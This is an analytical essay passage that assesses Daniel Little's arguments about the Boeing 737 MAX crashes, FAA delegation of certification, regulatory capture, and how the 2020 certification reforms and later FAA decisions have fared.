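The FAA's key engineers did not know what MCAS could do, so they could not have seen a safety problem and given way to the industry, as officials do in a plain case of capture.

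There is better evidence that the FAA gave way to Boeing on other matters. A July 2019 New York Times investigation describes a dispute over a pair of cables unrelated to MCAS. Many FAA engineers wanted Boeing to redesign the cables for safety reasons, but Boeing resisted and FAA managers sided with the company. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure, though those tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

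A defender of Little could say that capture happens earlier, when the rules are written. Manufacturers certainly benefit from a system in which they decide which changes are significant. But the system may also have an innocent origin, because limiting review to what has changed saves the FAA from re-examining parts that have flown safely for decades. Deciding between capture and this innocent explanation would require a history of the rule, which Little does not provide.

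Of the three explanations, missing information best explains the FAA's weakened review of MCAS. Poor guidance explains why the FAA did not notice what was missing. Regulatory capture may explain the poor guidance, but most of the evidence for it concerns other decisions.

### The case for delegation

In March Little quoted a brief summary of the case for delegation by Thomas Kaplan of the New York Times. In Kaplan's summary, delegation frees FAA staff for critical work, draws on the industry's expertise, and gets new aircraft to market faster. The special committee gives the fullest defense of delegation.

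The FAA's certification service has about 1,340 staff and relies on roughly 7,500 private designees. The committee says that without them, the agency would need many more technical staff or a backlog would delay the industry. It also argues that engineers who leave industry for the FAA gradually lose touch with new technology, while designees work with it every day. View from the Wing's *Why the FAA Delegates Certification to Boeing* goes further, saying that no government agency could have the necessary expertise.

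Delegation is also an old practice. Boeing employees acted as individual designees for the 707 in the 1950s, and the FAA's predecessor approved the first delegated manufacturer in 1956. When Congress reviewed the system in 1973, Representative Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the NTSB said the few problems it had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself. Congress did not change the system. Canada and the European Union also use forms of delegation.

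The committee rejects the term "self-certification". Some decisions always stay with the FAA, including exemptions and special conditions for novel designs. The company must shield unit members from commercial pressure and give them a way to report it anonymously. The committee admits that business and safety priorities can still conflict.

Deaths on US airlines also fell, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. Even the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, which is critical of the FAA, notes a 95% fall over the 20 years before 2018.

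These figures are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about delegation than they seem. Fiscal year 1996 was unusually bad because it included both the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters. Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal year 2019, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019. With about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 comes to six deaths, so the figure leaves out the 346 people who died on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines. One country's airline fatality rate is a poor test of how well its regulator certifies aircraft that fly worldwide. The committee also credits better technology, training and procedures, and nobody has separated their effects from those of delegation.

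The committee provides weaker evidence about what happened with the MAX, since it describes its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and says it did not set out to find fault. It also worked within an advisory body created by the 2018 Act, possibly the industry-centered group that Little objects to. These limits do not refute its argument about staffing, which is the hardest part for Little to answer.

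### Little's reply

Little partly answers the argument that a shortage of FAA staff justifies delegation. In the March post, he says Congress encouraged delegation to hold down the FAA's budget. If so, the shortage is partly a result of that policy, which makes it an odd justification for it. He answers the claim that stricter regulation would stifle innovation by quoting Perrow, who knew of no safety innovation that regulation had stifled. The committee gives no example either.

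Little doesn't discuss the safety record, but he concedes much of the argument about expertise. In October he wrote that expertise, funding and industry resistance would make effective regulation "a huge challenge" even without the hostility to regulation that he dates to the Reagan years. He calls how to design a better regulator the "much harder question" and leaves it open.

He also says that delegation in aviation has "gone too far", which implies that some delegation is acceptable, though he never says how much. His view is therefore closer to that of the Joint Authorities Technical Review than his talk of capture suggests.

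In December, Little looked to public interest groups and the press to counter corporate power, and predicted that newspaper coverage of the FAA would almost certainly lead to improvements. But journalists began reporting on MCAS only after flight 610 crashed.

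## What lessons does Little draw, and how have they fared since?

Little offers no detailed proposal for regulating automated flight controls, and in his October 2019 post on Understanding Society he leaves open the "much harder question" of how to design a better regulator. His lessons come mostly from other posts, written between 2016 and 2023, mainly about refineries, space shuttles and nuclear plants. He rarely applies them to MCAS, and two of the posts were written before either crash.

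### A safety officer who can stop work

In April 2018, six months before the Lion Air crash, Little drew a lesson from the Challenger disaster in *Empowering the safety officer?* on Understanding Society. He argued that managers responsible for schedules and costs tend to give safety a lower priority than most people would expect, so a company doing dangerous work should have an officer outside the normal chain of command whose own interest is in safety and who can stop the work. Little thinks there is a good chance that such an officer would have listened to Thiokol's engineers and delayed the launch until the weather in Florida was warmer.

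Some hospitals go further and let anyone on a surgical team stop an operation, which Little says reduces serious errors. But he doubts this works everywhere. James Mahaffey's *Atomic Accidents* describes several nuclear accidents that happened because workers improvised. Little concludes that a nuclear plant's safety officer should make sure people follow the set procedures, and should not exercise independent judgment about how to respond. He suggests working out in which kinds of operation someone should have the power to call a halt, but doesn't do so himself.

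Little never applied his distinction to the MAX, but it is useful there. Designing an aircraft takes years, and a pause costs money but endangers nobody, so a power to halt the work is appropriate. A cockpit in an emergency is more like a reactor control room, and the pilots of flight 610 needed the right checklist.

A safety officer at Boeing could have done the most good after the test pilot responded slowly to MCAS in the simulator in November 2012. Boeing recorded the finding, but nobody had the job of holding up MCAS until engineers had dealt with it. The officer might have been less useful in June 2016, because people who didn't see repeated MCAS activation as a safety matter might never have mentioned it.

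### Leveson and control of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, thinks accidents happen because of inadequate control. Little explained her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (Understanding Society, July 2016). STAMP treats a technology and the organizations around it as a series of levels, each of which imposes constraints on the one below and receives feedback from it. One of Leveson's example constraints is that the power must never be on while an access door is open. A design that was safe at first can become unsafe if its constraints stop working as the system changes.

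For MCAS, one such constraint would be that the software must never trim the nose down further than a pilot can counter with the column. Boeing's redesign enforces this, and the original didn't. Leveson's model also directs attention to what each level believed about the one below:

- MCAS relied on one vane for the angle of attack.
- The Lion Air pilots had a manual that didn't mention MCAS.
- Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
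- Many FAA staff still had the weaker version of MCAS in mind.

A second sensor would have corrected only the first of these. The drawback is that after a crash, anyone can name the constraint that would have prevented it. Constraints can help prevent a crash only if engineers write them down early and check them again after each change, such as the one in March 2016.

Little also suggests that accident analysis is well suited to Bayesian methods, which can combine measured failure rates with expert estimates and revise both as evidence comes in. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was one such estimate, and the 2012 simulator test should have changed it substantially.

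### Can an organization be reliably safe?

In *High reliability organizations* (Understanding Society, December 2019), Little considers a more hopeful school of thought than Perrow's. Its members study "high reliability organizations", which they believe can run dangerous technology safely through good design and management. Little asks whether such arrangements consistently work or are "more chimera than reality", but doesn't settle the question.

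Little reviews five maxims from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe: pay attention to weak signals, avoid extreme simplification, stay close to operations, maintain resilience, and defer to expertise. He applies only the third to Boeing, saying that moving its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers in Seattle, showed a hands-off attitude. This is weak evidence, because Boeing's headquarters were already in Chicago when it designed the tanker's more cautious MCAS.

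Some of the other maxims fit better. Weick and Sutcliffe use the term extreme simplification for classifying something unexpected as familiar and harmless, as Boeing did when it classified an MCAS failure as "runaway stabilizer". Resilience includes avoiding single-point failures. But deferring to expertise might not have helped, since the people who discounted the warnings about MCAS were experts.

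Little points out that one could score organizations on these maxims before anything goes wrong. He has not tried this with the maxims or with his own five signs of dysfunction.

### Safety cases and case studies

Little returned to the MAX in May 2023 in *Sources of technology failure*, a survey in Understanding Society. He gives one sentence to Hopkins's argument for "safety case" regulation, which he finds very persuasive. This regulation requires a company to convince the regulator, with evidence, that it has identified its operation's hazards and can control them. Little pairs safety cases with HAZOP (hazard and operability) analysis, in which a team goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or reading departed from what the designers intended.

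A HAZOP team studying MCAS would soon have asked what happens if the angle-of-attack reading stays too high. But Boeing's engineers did consider a false reading, and they underrated the danger. Their safety assessment was already something like a small safety case, and the FAA's 2019 draft report concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from it. A safety case would have helped only if it covered MCAS as a whole and the FAA had people who could challenge it.

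A safety case would also have left the analysis to Boeing. That is awkward for Little, who complains in the same post that manufacturers can distort delegated regulation. He could reply that the regulator still decides whether to accept the manufacturer's argument.

Little ends the post by imagining a world in which executives and staff in risky industries have read four to six detailed studies of major accidents, including the MAX. "It would be a safer world," he writes. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia, also on his reading list, gives some reason for doubt. NASA lost Columbia in 2003, after having 17 years to study Challenger, and by Little's own account senior managers dismissed the evidence of a foam strike because earlier strikes had done no serious harm.

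Little's more practical remark is that many executives call safety their first priority but then track working days lost to injuries. That figure can be excellent even when an explosion is about to happen.

### Did press coverage improve certification?

In his December 2019 post on Understanding Society, Little looked for a "powerful constituency for safety". He doubted that the public could be one, partly because its concern is often local. People on Long Island fought the Shoreham nuclear plant, but people in Chicago and Dallas did not mobilize. Groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists can stay active for longer. Little also forecast that newspaper coverage would "almost certainly" improve certification, and events since then allow a test of that forecast.

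A year later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Several of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes correspond to particular failures in the MAX program.

| What happened with the MAX | What the 2020 Act requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual | Manuals must describe automated flight controls and how to respond if they fail |
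| Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents on the stronger MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including new discoveries, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Boeing assumed a four-second response | Safety assessments must use realistic response times, and the FAA must get the data and assumptions behind them |
| The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant | Manufacturers must assess every change that the FAA considers significant |
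| Boeing promised Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulator training | Manufacturers may not offer buyers financial incentives tied to pilot training |

The duty to disclose failures rated hazardous or catastrophic might not have caught MCAS, because Boeing could have rated the failure too low. But manufacturers must also disclose any bad handling characteristic that they need software to correct, whatever its rating, and MCAS existed to correct one. The ban on training incentives may matter most, since it removes one reason for presenting a powerful new function as a small change.

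The Act also repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. It stops the FAA from rewarding staff for meeting certification deadlines. FAA employees may no longer supervise the oversight of a manufacturer they worked for within the past year. This rule would not have covered Ali Bahrami, one of Little's examples of the revolving door, because he returned to the FAA from a trade association.

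Little's forecast therefore came true, at least for the law, but it was a safe prediction. Congress would probably have acted without the newspaper investigations, because 346 people had died and the MAX was grounded worldwide. The Congressional Research Service says the crashes prompted the changes. The repeal of the 2018 provisions is the change that press coverage most likely brought about, because few people would otherwise have noticed those provisions.

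New laws can also fail in practice, so the FAA's recent approvals of aircraft designs are better evidence. The FAA (2026) certified the design of the MAX 7, the smallest model, on 3 August 2026. It says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and safety assessments, the kind of work it had delegated to Boeing late in the first MAX's certification. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts.

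In October the FAA approved the MAX 10, the first airliner certified under the Act's full requirements, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. It has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing's other MAX models must also get protection against false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence stall warnings like the one that began as flight 610 left the ground. The deadline for aircraft already in service is October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash, although they have had the redesigned MCAS since they resumed flying.

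The FAA is describing its own work, and it will take years of flying to know how good the review was. Still, the agency's engineers seem to have examined flight controls much more closely than they did in 2016.

### Are the FAA's delegates independent now?

ODA unit members have a job rather like that of Little's safety officer. Little never made this comparison, but the three conditions in his post can be applied to them.

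| Little's condition | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| An interest in safety, separate from the business | Boeing paid them, and some assessed designs they had helped to settle | Boeing still pays them, and its decisions on salaries and furloughs can still punish them |
| Independence from line managers | Boeing selected them, and some managers pressed them for quick approvals | The FAA approves or rejects each nominee, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere |
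| Power to stop work | They could withhold an approval but not halt design or production | Much the same |

The second condition has improved most. The Act counts threats and distracting extra duties as interference, and companies must investigate complaints and report them to the FAA. The FAA must also assign its own advisers to the ODA units of large manufacturers, and nobody may stop unit members from talking to those advisers.

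Separating unit members' interests from the company's is harder to do by law. The problem extends beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a whistleblower at GE Aviation who had to prepare engines for tests and then run the same tests on the FAA's behalf. Under the 2020 Act, most unit members are still expected to be employees, contractors or consultants of the company they check.

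Congress also ordered an expert panel to examine delegation at makers of large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The FAA was supposed to set up the panel within 30 days, but it first met in March 2023, more than two years later. The panel reviewed over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted more than 250 interviews. Its report came out in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

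The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for interference and retaliation. Unit members and others doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who raised concerns. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture, and that employees at every level were poorly informed about safety measurements. The last finding supports Little's remark about executives, though the panel's point covers more than lost working days.

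Boeing's Chief Aerospace Safety Office comes closer to Little's idea. Its staff focus mainly on safety and work outside the division that builds airliners. This gives them a separate interest and some distance from production managers, but the officer Little had in mind would also need the power to overrule those managers.

### The door plug and the last check before delivery

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midflight. The aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that hold the plug in place, a failure of production rather than of software or design. This failure fits faulty manufacturing, the last of Little's five signs of dysfunction at Boeing, better than either crash does.

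But it is weak evidence against delegation. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished MAX needs, so government inspectors, not Boeing's delegates, had cleared this plane. A check at the end of production could hardly have found bolts missing behind the cabin lining.

The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX jets Boeing could build, which is about as close as a regulator comes to the power to halt work that Little describes. A limit also reduces the incentive to hurry. The agency raised it in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). By the summer of 2026, it had risen from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

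The FAA has also returned the final check to Boeing. It renewed the company's ODA for three years from June 2025. The FAA (2025) then let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA (2026) announced on 17 July 2026 that Boeing could issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July, because both sides had reported comparable production quality over eight months.

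Having the FAA and Boeing's delegates inspect in alternating weeks was a sensible test, since both saw aircraft from the same factories. But the delegates knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff, and they may behave differently once the comparison is over. The test also couldn't reveal faults that both sides missed, such as missing bolts in places inspectors couldn't see. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, when someone might have caught the fault in the door plug.

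None of this changes who approves designs. Both crashed aircraft carried MCAS as the FAA had approved it, so the software would have passed even a perfect factory inspection. How the FAA reviewed the MAX 7 and MAX 10 therefore matters more to the risk of another MCAS than who signs the certificate for each aircraft.

### Is the attention fading?

The expert panel quotes the safety researcher James Reason, who warned that companies converted to the "safety faith" by a bad accident often lapse. Little expected the public to lapse in the same way.

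There are signs of this in Washington. After the crashes, Congress turned from speeding up certification to making it safer. On 30 September 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked, "can we move faster?", and warned that slow approvals could leave the United States behind China. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*, notes that approval of the MAX 7 took more than eight years. The FAA had already proposed in June to write its most common exemptions and special conditions into the general rules. It expects this change to reduce costs and delays while maintaining or improving safety.

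That proposal may well be harmless. If the FAA repeatedly grants the same exemption, it might as well change the rule, and nothing Ryan describes would undo the 2020 disclosure requirements. Duffy also said that flying had to stay safe. But the pressure for speed returned within six years of the Act, and the deadline for fixing the existing MAX fleet is still three years away.
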